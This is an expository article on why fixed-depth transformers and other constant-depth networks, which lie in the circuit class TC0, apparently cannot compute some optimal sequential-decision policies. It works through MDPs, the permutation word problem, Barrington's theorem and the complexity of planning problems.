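# Circuit-complexity limits on fixed-depth networks computing optimal sequential decisions

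## Policies, planning problems and circuits

Circuit-complexity limits on neural networks are theorems about what a network can compute when its number of layers stays fixed while its input grows. For agents, these limits are most relevant to sequential decisions, where an action taken now changes which situations and rewards come later. Choosing well often requires working out consequences one step after another, but a network with a fixed number of layers performs only a fixed number of successive steps each time it runs. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, have this property. The best action can therefore be a well-defined function of the situation that no fixed-depth network can compute, regardless of training.

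The subject combines the theory of sequential decision problems, which describes them and defines what it means to solve them optimally, with circuit complexity. Circuit complexity measures how much computation a function needs and how much of it can run in parallel.

### Decision problems and optimal policies

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) uses a version with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some versions have no horizon and instead use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies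 a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, possibly a different one at different steps. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward from every state, and the value function V(s, h) is that highest expected total, counted from state s at step h to the end. The Bellman equation ties the values at one step to the values at the next:

V(s, h) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h + 1) ], with V = 0 after the last step.

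In a simple example, a machine is either good or worn, and there are three days in which to use it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn with probability 1/2. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing that day, but it is good the next morning. The calculation works backwards from the last day.

| Day | Value if good | Value if worn | Best action if worn |
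|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | run |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | repair |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.7 | repair |

On day 2, for example, a good machine is worth 1 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.4 = 1.7. A worn one is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 if the owner runs it and 0 + 1 = 1 if the owner repairs it. An owner who starts with a worn machine and considers only each day's earnings collects 1.2 over the three days, compared with 1.7 under the optimal policy.

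Each row of the table depends on the row above it, so a horizon of a thousand days requires a thousand rounds of calculation in sequence. But the resulting policy is just to repair a worn machine unless it is the last day, which is easy to apply whatever the horizon. It is not obvious in advance which decision problems will have such simple policies.

Fixed-depth networks seem unable to compute the optimal policy for the following game. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. A dealer rearranges the cups n times in full view, and the player then points to a cup and earns 1 if the ball is there. The player never sees the ball during the game, so the policy has to take the whole history of rearrangements as its input, as policies generally must when part of the state is hidden. The optimal policy is to track the ball and point to the cup it ends up under. The game is based on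 multiplying a list of permutations of five objects, which is known as the word problem for the group S5.

Multiplying permutations here means carrying out one rearrangement after another, as two examples from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) show. The permutation 42315 swaps the cups in places 1 and 4, while 12534 moves the cups in places 5, 3 and 4 to places 3, 4 and 5 respectively. If the cups start in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, applying 42315 gives 4, 2, 3, 1, 5, and then applying 12534 gives 4, 2, 5, 3, 1. Applying the two permutations in the opposite order gives 3, 2, 5, 1, 4. Because the result depends on the order, counting how often each permutation occurred is not enough to determine the final arrangement.

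### Searching at the moment of action, or answering at once

An agent can look ahead when it acts. A conventional chess program uses the rules to play out lines of moves and replies, then picks the move with the best outcome, and it can search longer in a harder position. An amortized policy is instead a trained network that takes in the position and outputs a move without searching, in one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. It is called amortized, a term from accounting, because every later decision draws on the computation done in training.

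Feng and Zhong classify methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward) by what the learner tries to approximate. A learner may approximate the model, meaning the transitions and rewards. The model includes, for example, the fact that a worn machine earns 0.4, but the learner still has to plan. A learner may instead approximate the optimal policy, which gives the action directly. Or it may approximate the optimal value of each action in each state and take the action with the highest value. Choosing that action only requires comparing a few numbers, so the look-ahead has to happen inside the network, as it does for a policy.

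Even if a network learns from the output of a search that ran for months, its layers must still compute the function it has learned each time it acts. The circuit depth needed to compute that function does not depend on how long the training took.

### Circuits, and why depth counts steps

Complexity theorists use Boolean circuits to define "deep" precisely. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a network of gates without loops. The circuit takes bits as input, each gate computes a simple function of the bits on its incoming wires, and the last gate outputs the answer. The usual gates are AND, OR and NOT. Some definitions also allow majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates lie on the longest route from any input bit to the answer.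 A gate's fan-in is how many wires enter it.

A gate cannot compute its output until its inputs are ready, but gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time. Depth is thus the number of rounds the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors, and size is roughly the total work. Fan-in limits how quickly a circuit can combine its input bits. With two-input gates, an output that depends on 1,024 bits needs at least ten layers, because each layer can at most double the number of bits a gate's value depends on. With unbounded fan-in, a single gate can read all 1,024 at once.

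A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a circuit family supplies one circuit for every length n. A family has "constant depth" if the same depth bound holds for every n, and "polynomial size" if the size of its circuits is at most some fixed power of n. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe transformers the same way, with a longer input making the circuit wider but never deeper.

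A player who follows the cup game as it happens performs one composition per rearrangement and needs to remember only the current order, one of 120 possibilities. For 1,024 rearrangements, that takes 1,023 compositions in a row. But composition is associative, so helpers working in parallel could compose the rearrangements in neighbouring pairs, then compose the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Seven bits are enough to write down any of the 120 permutations, so a small circuit of fixed size can compose two of them, and a circuit with depth proportional to the logarithm of n can compose all n rearrangements.

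A crude way for a circuit to combine the rearrangements in a constant number of rounds is to use lookup tables, with a gate for each possible block of rearrangements and further gates that collect the answer. Two levels of tables, each covering blocks of 32, handle 1,024 rearrangements, but each table needs 120³² rows, more than 10⁶⁶. Five levels with blocks of four need about 207 million rows per table, and ten levels with blocks of two need 14,400. If the number of levels stays fixed at k while n grows, each table needs about 120 to the power n^(1/k) rows, which eventually outgrows every polynomial. Majority gates might conceivably allow a more efficient method. Complexity theorists believe they do not, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes lower bounds of this strength against general constant-depth threshold circuits, which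 use majority gates, as a central open problem.

In a non-uniform family, the circuit for inputs of length 100 may have nothing in common with the circuit for length 101. If the answer to a question depends only on the length of the input, each circuit can therefore have the right answer built in, even if no algorithm could ever find it. In a uniform family, one simple procedure produces the circuit for every n, and Kolaitis and Sengupta consider only these families. A single set of trained weights that runs on inputs of all lengths is close to a uniform family, while a separate, unrelated network for each problem size is more like a non-uniform one. Impossibility results against non-uniform circuits are stronger because they cover both cases.

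### The ladder of complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved with a given amount of some resource. The table below lists the nine classes that matter for optimal decisions. Each class contains the ones above it, provided the circuit classes are uniform.

| Class | Resource | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates | add two binary numbers |
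| TC0 | the same, with majority gates | multiply two binary numbers |
| NC1 | logarithmic depth, polynomial size; two-input gates | multiply a list of permutations of five objects |
| L | working memory logarithmic in n | given the links of a chain in scrambled order, find which of two points comes first |
| NL | the same memory, with lucky guesses allowed | decide whether a path leads from A to B along one-way streets |
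| P | polynomial time | find the output of a given circuit on a given input |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | find 300 people in a social network who all know each other |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory | decide whether a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" is true, for x, y and so on each 0 or 1 |
| EXPTIME | exponential time | decide who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board |

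Most of the inclusions have short explanations. A tree of two-input gates can count n bits in logarithmic depth, so it can replace a majority gate, and TC0 lies inside NC1. A machine can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth while storing little more than the path to the current gate, so NC1 lies inside L. Logarithmic memory can hold a few pointers into the input, and it allows only polynomially many configurations. A polynomial-time algorithm can map all of them, including those reached by guessing, so NL lies inside P. A machine with polynomial memory can try every candidate solution to an NP problem by reusing the same space, so NP lies inside PSPACE. Polynomial memory allows at most exponentially many configurations, so such a machine either halts within exponential time or loops forever, and PSPACE therefore lies inside EXPTIME.

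Among neighbouring classes in the table, only TC0 has been proved larger than the one before it, AC0. The most famous open case, P versus NP, was still unresolved on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

### Completeness, and what is special about five

Because so few separations have been proved, theorists mostly compare problems with each other. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Fortnow's example is finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. This problem translates into map colouring, the travelling salesman problem and tens of thousands of others, and each of them translates back, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. A problem is complete for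 a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, which makes complete problems the hardest in their class.

A reduction from one problem to another must take little computation, or it could solve the first problem itself. For NC1, the usual choice is a reduction in AC0. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) records that the permutation product is complete for NC1 under such reductions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) includes the uniform version of this result and lists the scrambled-chain problem as complete for L. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compute the permutation product, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. This consequence is the main reason to believe that they cannot, and is much stronger evidence than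 repeated failures to find such a circuit.

The completeness result goes back to David Barrington's *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986), which studied programs that read one input bit at a time and keep track only of which of a few places they have reached. Barrington proved that five places are enough for everything in NC1, which refuted a standing conjecture. Such a program can determine whether most of its input bits are 1, even though it seems to have nowhere to keep a count. A theorem in UMass' *Lecture 17* shows that if the number of places may grow polynomially with n, uniform programs of this kind capture exactly L.

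Barrington's proof converts a logic circuit into a list of permutations of five cups. A permutation σ represents "true", and leaving the cups in place represents "false". To compute the AND of two statements, the second gets its own permutation τ, and the list becomes σ, τ, the inverse of σ, then the inverse of τ, with each move made only if its statement is true. If either statement is false, its two moves are skipped and any remaining moves cancel, so the cups end where they began. If both are true and σ and τ are well chosen, the cups end in a different order. Computational Complexity (2008) gives a pair that works: σ sends 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 to 5 and back to 1, and τ sends 1 to 3 to 5 to 4 to 2 and back to 1. The combined result is again a single cycle through all five places, so it can represent "true" in the next gate. NOT needs one extra fixed permutation, and OR can be built from AND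 and NOT. Each layer of gates makes the list at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth c · log₂ n becomes a list of at most about n^(2c) permutations, which is polynomial in n.

The construction fails with four objects because three rounds of nesting such combinations leave only the do-nothing permutation, whatever the starting moves. Algebraists call groups with this property solvable. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply permutations of four objects. With two objects, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which majority gates can determine by counting. With five or more objects, the result depends on the order of the permutations in a way that counting does not seem able to capture.

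Two moves are enough to make the problem hard. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024), a paper on decision problems with hidden states, proves NC1-completeness for a five-state machine in which one move rotates all five places and the other rotates only the first four. Doing the second move and then undoing the first swaps two neighbours, and combining that swap with the full rotation can produce all 120 orders. An agent that receives a stream of zeros and ones and must report which of five states the world is in can therefore face a problem as hard as any in NC1.

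The machine owner's problem and the cup player's problem both have simple rules, and both are easy to solve by working forwards or backwards one step at a time. A constant-depth circuit can compute an optimal policy for the machine owner at any horizon, but not for the cup player if TC0 and NC1 are different, as is commonly believed. This raises the question of which optimal policies constant-depth circuits can compute.

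## Why one forward pass is a shallow circuit

A transformer works with sums, products and exponentials, which do not look much like logic gates. But a computer stores every number as a string of bits, so each layer of the network turns some bits into others. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, used this to prove that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass. Suppose a transformer has d layers and stores what it computes at each position in at most c · log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. Then a uniform family of threshold circuits of polynomial size gives the same outputs, with depth

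3 + (9 + 2D) · d,

where D is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. D is itself a constant, so the formula does not contain n. For a network of 80 layers the depth is 723 + 160D, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

Such a network can therefore solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of this kind can play the cup game optimally for every number of rearrangements.

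### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes as input a sequence of n tokens, which are short pieces of text or, for an agent, other symbols that describe its situation. An embedding step turns each token and its position into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates all n vectors, first using attention to mix information between positions and then applying a small feedforward network to each position separately.

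Kolaitis and Sengupta set out the standard form of attention. Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score s(i, j) measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [ exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, n)) ]

Position i then receives the average of all n values, weighted by these weights. After the last layer, an output step uses the vector at the last position to choose an answer, which for an agent is an action.

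Layer 5 can't be computed until layer 4 is finished, but within a layer, no position depends on another position's output from that layer. Graphics processors can therefore process thousands of positions at once, which is a large part of why transformers are practical to train on large amounts of text.

### From layers to gates

Most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A function of c · log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only for that input, and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. Together with the NOT gates, this takes depth 3 and polynomial size. If n is 1,024 and each vector has 20 bits, the table for a function of one vector has about a million rows. The table for a function of two vectors has about a trillion, or n⁴, which is huge but still polynomial in n.

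A lookup table can hold any function, so what the network has learned makes no difference. Lookup tables failed in the cup game because each had to cover a block of rearrangements whose length grew as a power of n, but here each table covers only a few vectors of c · log₂ n bits.

The circuit for the whole network follows the order of the computation:

| Step | What the circuit computes | Method | Depth |
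|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (once) | a vector for each token and its position | table | 3 |
| Scores | exp(s(i, j)) for every pair of positions | table | 3 |
| Softmax total | the sum of the n scores for each position i | addition | D |
| Weighted values | score divided by total, times the value at j | table | 3 |
| Average | the sum of the n weighted values | addition | D |
| Feedforward | the new vector at each position | table | 3 |

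The last five steps make up one layer, with a combined depth of 9 + 2D. Each layer's output bits are the next layer's input, so d layers have depth d(9 + 2D). A layer usually has several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, but they run in parallel and add no depth. The feedforward table also covers the smaller operations in real transformers, such as rescaling each vector and adding a layer's input to its output.

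AND, OR and NOT gates can do the division in constant depth because the numbers have only about log₂ n bits. These gates cannot even multiply two n-bit numbers in constant depth. Only the two additions combine information from all n positions, and no lookup table of polynomial size could handle them.

### Adding n numbers in constant depth

Adding 100 numbers in pairs, as with the rearrangements in the cup game, takes seven rounds. Majority gates allow a faster method, which is easiest to see in decimal. If we split each number into two-digit blocks, the 100 blocks in any one place add up to at most 100 × 99 = 9,900. This has four digits, so each total fits within its own place and the next. The totals for the odd-numbered places therefore fit side by side without overlapping and form one long number. The totals for the even-numbered places form another, leaving two numbers to add instead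 of 100.

In binary, the blocks have about log₂ n bits and the total in each place is at most about n². The circuit finds this total by testing in parallel whether it is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to the maximum. A majority gate can perform each test if some of its inputs are constants and each bit is repeated according to its value, so that a bit worth 4 enters on four wires. The total is the number t for which "at least t" is true and "at least t + 1" is false, and OR gates can convert t to binary.

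Adding the final two numbers needs no majority gates. A carry arrives at a given place exactly when both numbers have a 1 at some lower place and every place in between has a 1 in at least one of them. A circuit can check all the lower places at once.

Transformers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a few significant digits multiplied by a power of two. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit first shifts these numbers to a common scale, which turns them into integers. With c · log₂ n bits per number, the exponents are small enough for the integers to have polynomially many bits. The circuit adds the integers exactly and rounds the sum to the original precision.

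### One procedure for every length

So far this shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n. To make the family uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a machine that prints the circuit for length n using memory proportional to log n. It goes through the layers, positions and table rows in order, so it needs little more than a few counters and enough space to compute one table entry at a time. Uniformity allows a direct comparison between transformers and classes such as L and P.

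Other proofs have made the uniformity requirement stricter. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), a procedure must answer any question about a single gate, or about whether a wire joins two gates, in time proportional to log n. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) extends uniformity to a simplified form of attention that theorists often use, in which a position takes a plain average over the highest-scoring positions.

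### How precision and attention change the result

Transformers stay within TC0 even if the precision of their numbers increases from c · log₂ n bits to any polynomial in n, as Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. Lookup tables would be too large at this precision, because a function of n bits would need 2ⁿ rows, so Chiang's circuits do the arithmetic instead. Threshold circuits of constant depth can divide and can multiply n numbers together. They can therefore compute an exponential by adding up enough terms of its Taylor series, all in parallel. Adding floating-point numbers is harder than it was with c · log₂ n bits, because their sizes may differ enormously. Chiang groups numbers of similar size and shows that only the two largest groups can affect the rounded sum.

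These limits affect even quite simple tasks. Chiang gives the example of a logical formula made of zeros and ones, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match, but evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can evaluate formulas of every length.

The same reasoning applies to multilayer perceptrons, the feedforward networks that many game-playing and robotic agents use as policies. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. All these operations are on Chiang's list, so a perceptron with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units is also in TC0. However, each perceptron accepts inputs of only one size, so perceptrons for different problem sizes form a uniform family only if a simple procedure supplies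 all their weights.

A more restricted form of attention puts the network in a smaller circuit class. In unique hard attention, each position copies the value from the single position with the highest score, so the circuit has no values to add up. It can find the highest of n scores without counting, by comparing all pairs at once and using an AND gate to identify the score that is highest in every comparison. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that such networks lie in AC0 at any precision.

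Softmax attention is also limited to AC0 if the number of bits stays constant and the network rounds after every addition. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a format with three significant bits, in which 9 rounds to 8. So (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. Adding ones one at a time in this format never gets past 8, so eight ones and eight hundred ones give the same sum.

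Such a sum cannot keep track of odd and even either. Rounded addition preserves order, so adding the same number to two running totals never puts the smaller one ahead. Tracking odd and even would require the same input to swap two values back and forth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this property to prove that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the rounded sum in constant depth. The paper also proves that the TC0 result holds with rounding after every addition for fixed-point numbers of about log₂ n bits. It leaves open whether the result holds with such rounding for floating-point numbers, because the proofs for those assume that the network rounds only once, at the end of each sum.

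| Attention | Precision | The network lies in |
|---|---|---|
| unique hard | any | AC0 |
| softmax | constant, rounding after each addition | AC0 |
| softmax | proportional to log n | TC0 |
| softmax | polynomial in n | TC0 |
| average over the highest scores | exact fractions | TC0 |

Newer components do not seem to remove this limit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer with rotary position encodings, a common way of marking word order, is still in TC0. Networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token, or compare only some pairs of positions, reduce computation without adding sequential steps.

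Training on enormous amounts of data requires an architecture that processes many positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Some state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running memory, do have them.

### Filler tokens and width

TC0 is an upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, and an ordinary transformer may fall well short of it. A layer with n tokens compares at most n² pairs of positions, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ gates. Appending filler tokens to the input, such as a row of dots, can supply the missing capacity. These tokens contain no information but give the network more positions to compute in.

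*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with constant precision and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0. The construction uses one filler token for each gate and each wire of the circuit. Without filler tokens, the same transformers solve strictly fewer problems, at least in the non-uniform case.

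In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if its precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if its precision grows at least as fast as log n. This holds whether attention uses softmax or averages over the highest scores, and regardless of how wide the vectors are or how far the precision exceeds log n. The main condition is that each position has at least about log₂ n bits in total, because fewer bits cannot distinguish n positions. The result applies to uniform families and fixed-point numbers, and they warn that it may not carry over to floating-point numbers.

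Filler tokens can help a network, but they cannot take it out of TC0. They are the same for every input, so the network can process them all in parallel, one layer at a time. Adding n³ of them to an input of length n increases its length to n + n³, and the circuit for that length has the same depth and still has polynomial size. Tokens that the model generates are different because each one depends on the result of an earlier forward pass.

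Wider vectors also let each layer do more work in parallel, but they add no layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, provided that a procedure with logarithmic memory can produce its weights. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which no such transformer can evaluate every arithmetic expression, even modulo a small prime.

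Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also compared the effects of width and depth in trained networks. In a task similar to the cup game, each network received a list of permutations of five objects and had to output the combined permutation after each one. The task used only the 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps, which are enough to keep the problem NC1-complete. Each network trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal then recorded the furthest position at which the best network of each size was still at least 95% accurate.

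With the width fixed at 512, networks of 6 to 24 layers followed the rule

layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8,

so about five more layers doubled the length a network could handle. With six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, the rule was

length = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7,

so doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to the first rule, a network with 24 layers can handle about 313 permutations. Reaching that length with six layers would take a width of about 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion, if the second rule held that far. The width experiment covered only four widths, so this is a long extrapolation. But the theory leads one to expect the same pattern, with width growing faster than any polynomial in the length.

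### Fixed precision and deeper models

Real networks typically use 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the input is. A constant number of bits is less than c · log₂ n once n is large enough, so the TC0 result still applies. The stricter AC0 limit also applies if the network rounds after each addition.

The AC0 limit takes effect only on very long inputs, though. If a computer adds up ones one at a time, the total stops growing at 2,048 in the standard 16-bit format and at 16,777,216 in the 32-bit format. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input length. A network that keeps its totals in 32 bits can therefore count well enough for nearly any input it receives, so TC0 describes it better than AC0.

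Experiments support this. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. Deciding whether most input bits are 1 is outside AC0, but small transformers learned to do it, including on inputs longer than any in their training. They did much worse at deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even. A shallow circuit can solve that problem, which is in TC0, but the transformers failed to fit even their training examples. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. So a task being in TC0 is weak evidence that a trained network will learn it.

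Precision causes a bigger problem for the theorem in the other direction. A network with a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers at each position stores 65,536 bits per position, while log₂ of a million is only about 20. The constant c would have to be over 3,000, and the lookup tables would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. Circuits that do the arithmetic, like Chiang's, avoid these tables and are far smaller. However, a short input fits into one such vector, and the feedforward step can then process all of it at once. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their theorem does not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when n is small.

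Developers have built deeper models over time, and the theorem applies to each one separately because each has a fixed number of layers. The input length at which a model must start to fail can differ between models, and for problems like the cup game it grows exponentially with depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper proves that a transformer with 4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can track any system with a fixed number of states through n steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, the 32 layers in the smallest version of Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 are enough for 64 steps, and the 80 layers in the 70-billion-parameter version are enough for 262,144. The paper's own figures, 107 and 440,000 steps, leave out the rounding.

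These figures are for weights chosen by hand, which training may not find. The trained networks in the permutation experiment did better than the formula at the depths tested. With 24 layers, they managed 313 steps, while the formula guarantees only 16. A modern network may therefore have enough layers to follow the cup game for as long as a person would watch it.

This works because composing permutations in pairs takes only about log₂ n rounds. Models whose depth grows in proportion to log n are not a fixed-depth family, so the theorem does not confine them to TC0. But some problems may have no such shortcut. If the rounds needed for a decision grew in proportion to its horizon, four more layers would extend the horizon by a few steps instead of doubling it.

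## How hard optimal decisions are to compute

Chance, hidden information and opponents can all make planning harder. A compact problem description can too, because a page of rules may define more states than anyone could list. The table gives the complexity class for which each of the best-known planning problems is complete. "Listed" means that the input names every state.

| Problem | Complete for | Reason |
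|---|---|---|
| get from A to B in a listed graph | NL | a machine can guess the route step by step and remember only where it is |
| act optimally in a listed decision process with chance | P | linear programming solves it, and choices and coin flips can imitate logic gates |
| the same over a finite horizon, with no observations | NP | the plan is a fixed list of actions, which is easy to check |
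| the same over a finite horizon, with partial observations | PSPACE | observations and actions alternate like "for every" and "there is" in a formula |
| decide whether a plan exists, given rules for n yes/no variables | PSPACE | a plan may need nearly 2ⁿ steps, but a machine can store one state at a time |
| Sokoban | PSPACE | the positions of crates can act as a computer's memory |
| chess on an n-by-n board | EXPTIME | a game can last exponentially many moves, and each move has to allow for every reply |

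Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the results on decision processes with chance in 1987. Tom Bylander classified the complexity of planning from rules in 1994, and Joseph Culberson classified that of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes crates onto marked squares but cannot pull them, in 1997. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the chess result in 1981. Chess is the only problem in the table that provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ.

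Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that a player with partial observations most likely cannot act optimally with only polynomial time and memory during play, even after unlimited computation in advance.

### Choices and coin flips as logic gates

A decision process with chance can evaluate any logic circuit. Each gate becomes a state. At an OR gate, the player chooses which of the two inputs to move to, and at an AND gate, a coin flip determines the move. The player eventually reaches one of the circuit's input bits and earns 1 if the bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. NOT gates are unnecessary if the circuit also receives the opposite of every input bit.

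The player can be certain of earning 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. In (1 OR 0) AND (0 OR 0), for example, the coin sends the player to each bracket half the time. A good choice earns 1 in the first bracket, but no choice earns anything in the second. The optimal value is therefore ½, so the circuit outputs 0. Evaluating a given circuit is complete for P, so computing optimal values is at least as hard.

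Without the coin flips, only OR gates remain, and the problem is to decide whether some route leads to a 1, which is the graph problem in the first row of the table. An opponent who wants the player to lose can replace the coin, because a player who can win against every choice at the AND gates can also win whatever the coin does.

### Why the description matters

A hundred on/off switches have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. The rules for which switches can change, and when, may fit on one page, but a list of all the settings would not fit on any computer. Complexity theorists measure difficulty against the length of the input, so the same problem can be easy when the input is the full list and hard when it is the page of rules.

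The jump is this large because n switches describe 2ⁿ states. If a machine can guess, it can search a listed graph of N states using memory proportional to log N. When N is 2ⁿ, log N is proportional to n, so the search needs memory polynomial in the length of the rules. Guessing adds no power with that much memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Similarly, an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states takes exponential time in the number of switches.

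The same jump occurs in chess. Given a list of all positions, a computer can mark the checkmates, then the positions from which a player can force one on the next move, and keep working backwards. This takes polynomial time in the number of positions, but there are up to 13⁶⁴, or about 10⁷¹, ways to arrange pieces and empty squares on an ordinary board. A rule that ended every game after polynomially many moves would put chess in PSPACE, because a computer could then explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory.

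The difficulty of planning over a finite horizon can depend on how the horizon is written. A horizon of a million steps takes only 20 bits to write in binary, but working backwards through it takes a million rounds. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof that finite-horizon planning is EXPTIME-hard for explicitly listed decision processes with fixed rules when the horizon is written in binary. If the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the list, the problem is in P.

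### Good plans and shortest plans

Blocksworld, a standard test problem in planning, shows how much the difficulty of a problem can depend on whether the best plan is required. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and an agent may move one uncovered block at a time, to the table or onto another uncovered block. The goal is a given arrangement of towers.

An agent can always reach the goal by first putting every misplaced block on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal requires. Any plan must move every misplaced block at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. An agent can find this plan in time roughly proportional to the number of blocks.

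Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding a shortest blocks-world plan is NP-hard. Suppose A stands on B and C stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its destination, because the other is in the way. Moving both blocks to the table first takes four moves in total, while a shortest plan takes three: A to the table, C to B, A to D. In larger problems many such deadlocks overlap, and setting one block aside may resolve several of them. The difficulty is in finding the smallest set of blocks to set aside that resolves every deadlock.

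An agent that only has to reach the goal in Blocksworld can thus follow a simple rule. Sokoban has no such rule in general, because even deciding whether a level is solvable is PSPACE-complete.

### Being shown what will happen

Extra information can also make optimal planning harder. Pla and colleagues study an agent that sees, before it acts, which states every sequence of ℓ actions would actually lead to. A driver whose navigation app reports live traffic a few junctions ahead is in a similar position. The agent does not have to predict these chance outcomes, but it still has to decide how to use them.

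Pla and colleagues prove that computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time when ℓ = 1 and is NP-hard for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. Both results hold for discounted and long-run average rewards.

The difference comes from what the agent knows when it reaches a new state. With one step of look-ahead, it sees where each current action leads, but it arrives without having seen where its next actions will lead. One number per state is therefore enough to record the value of arriving there. With two steps, it has already seen where each of its next actions will lead. In a process with 100 states and 10 actions, there can be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of these outcomes, and the value of arriving depends on which one the agent has seen. The NP-hardness proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem unless P equals NP, which the large number of combinations would not do on its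 own.

In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly plans over a short forecast and carries out only the first action of each plan. If P and NP differ, no such controller can be both fast and optimal in every case, even with perfect forecasts.

### Games between P and NP

For decades, researchers have been unable to classify how hard some two-player games are to solve. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token forever along the arrows of an explicitly listed graph. Each arrow has a number, and one player tries to maximize the long-run average of the numbers along the token's path while the other tries to minimize it. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) reviews the known result that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the token's current position. When both players use such strategies, play eventually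 repeats a cycle.

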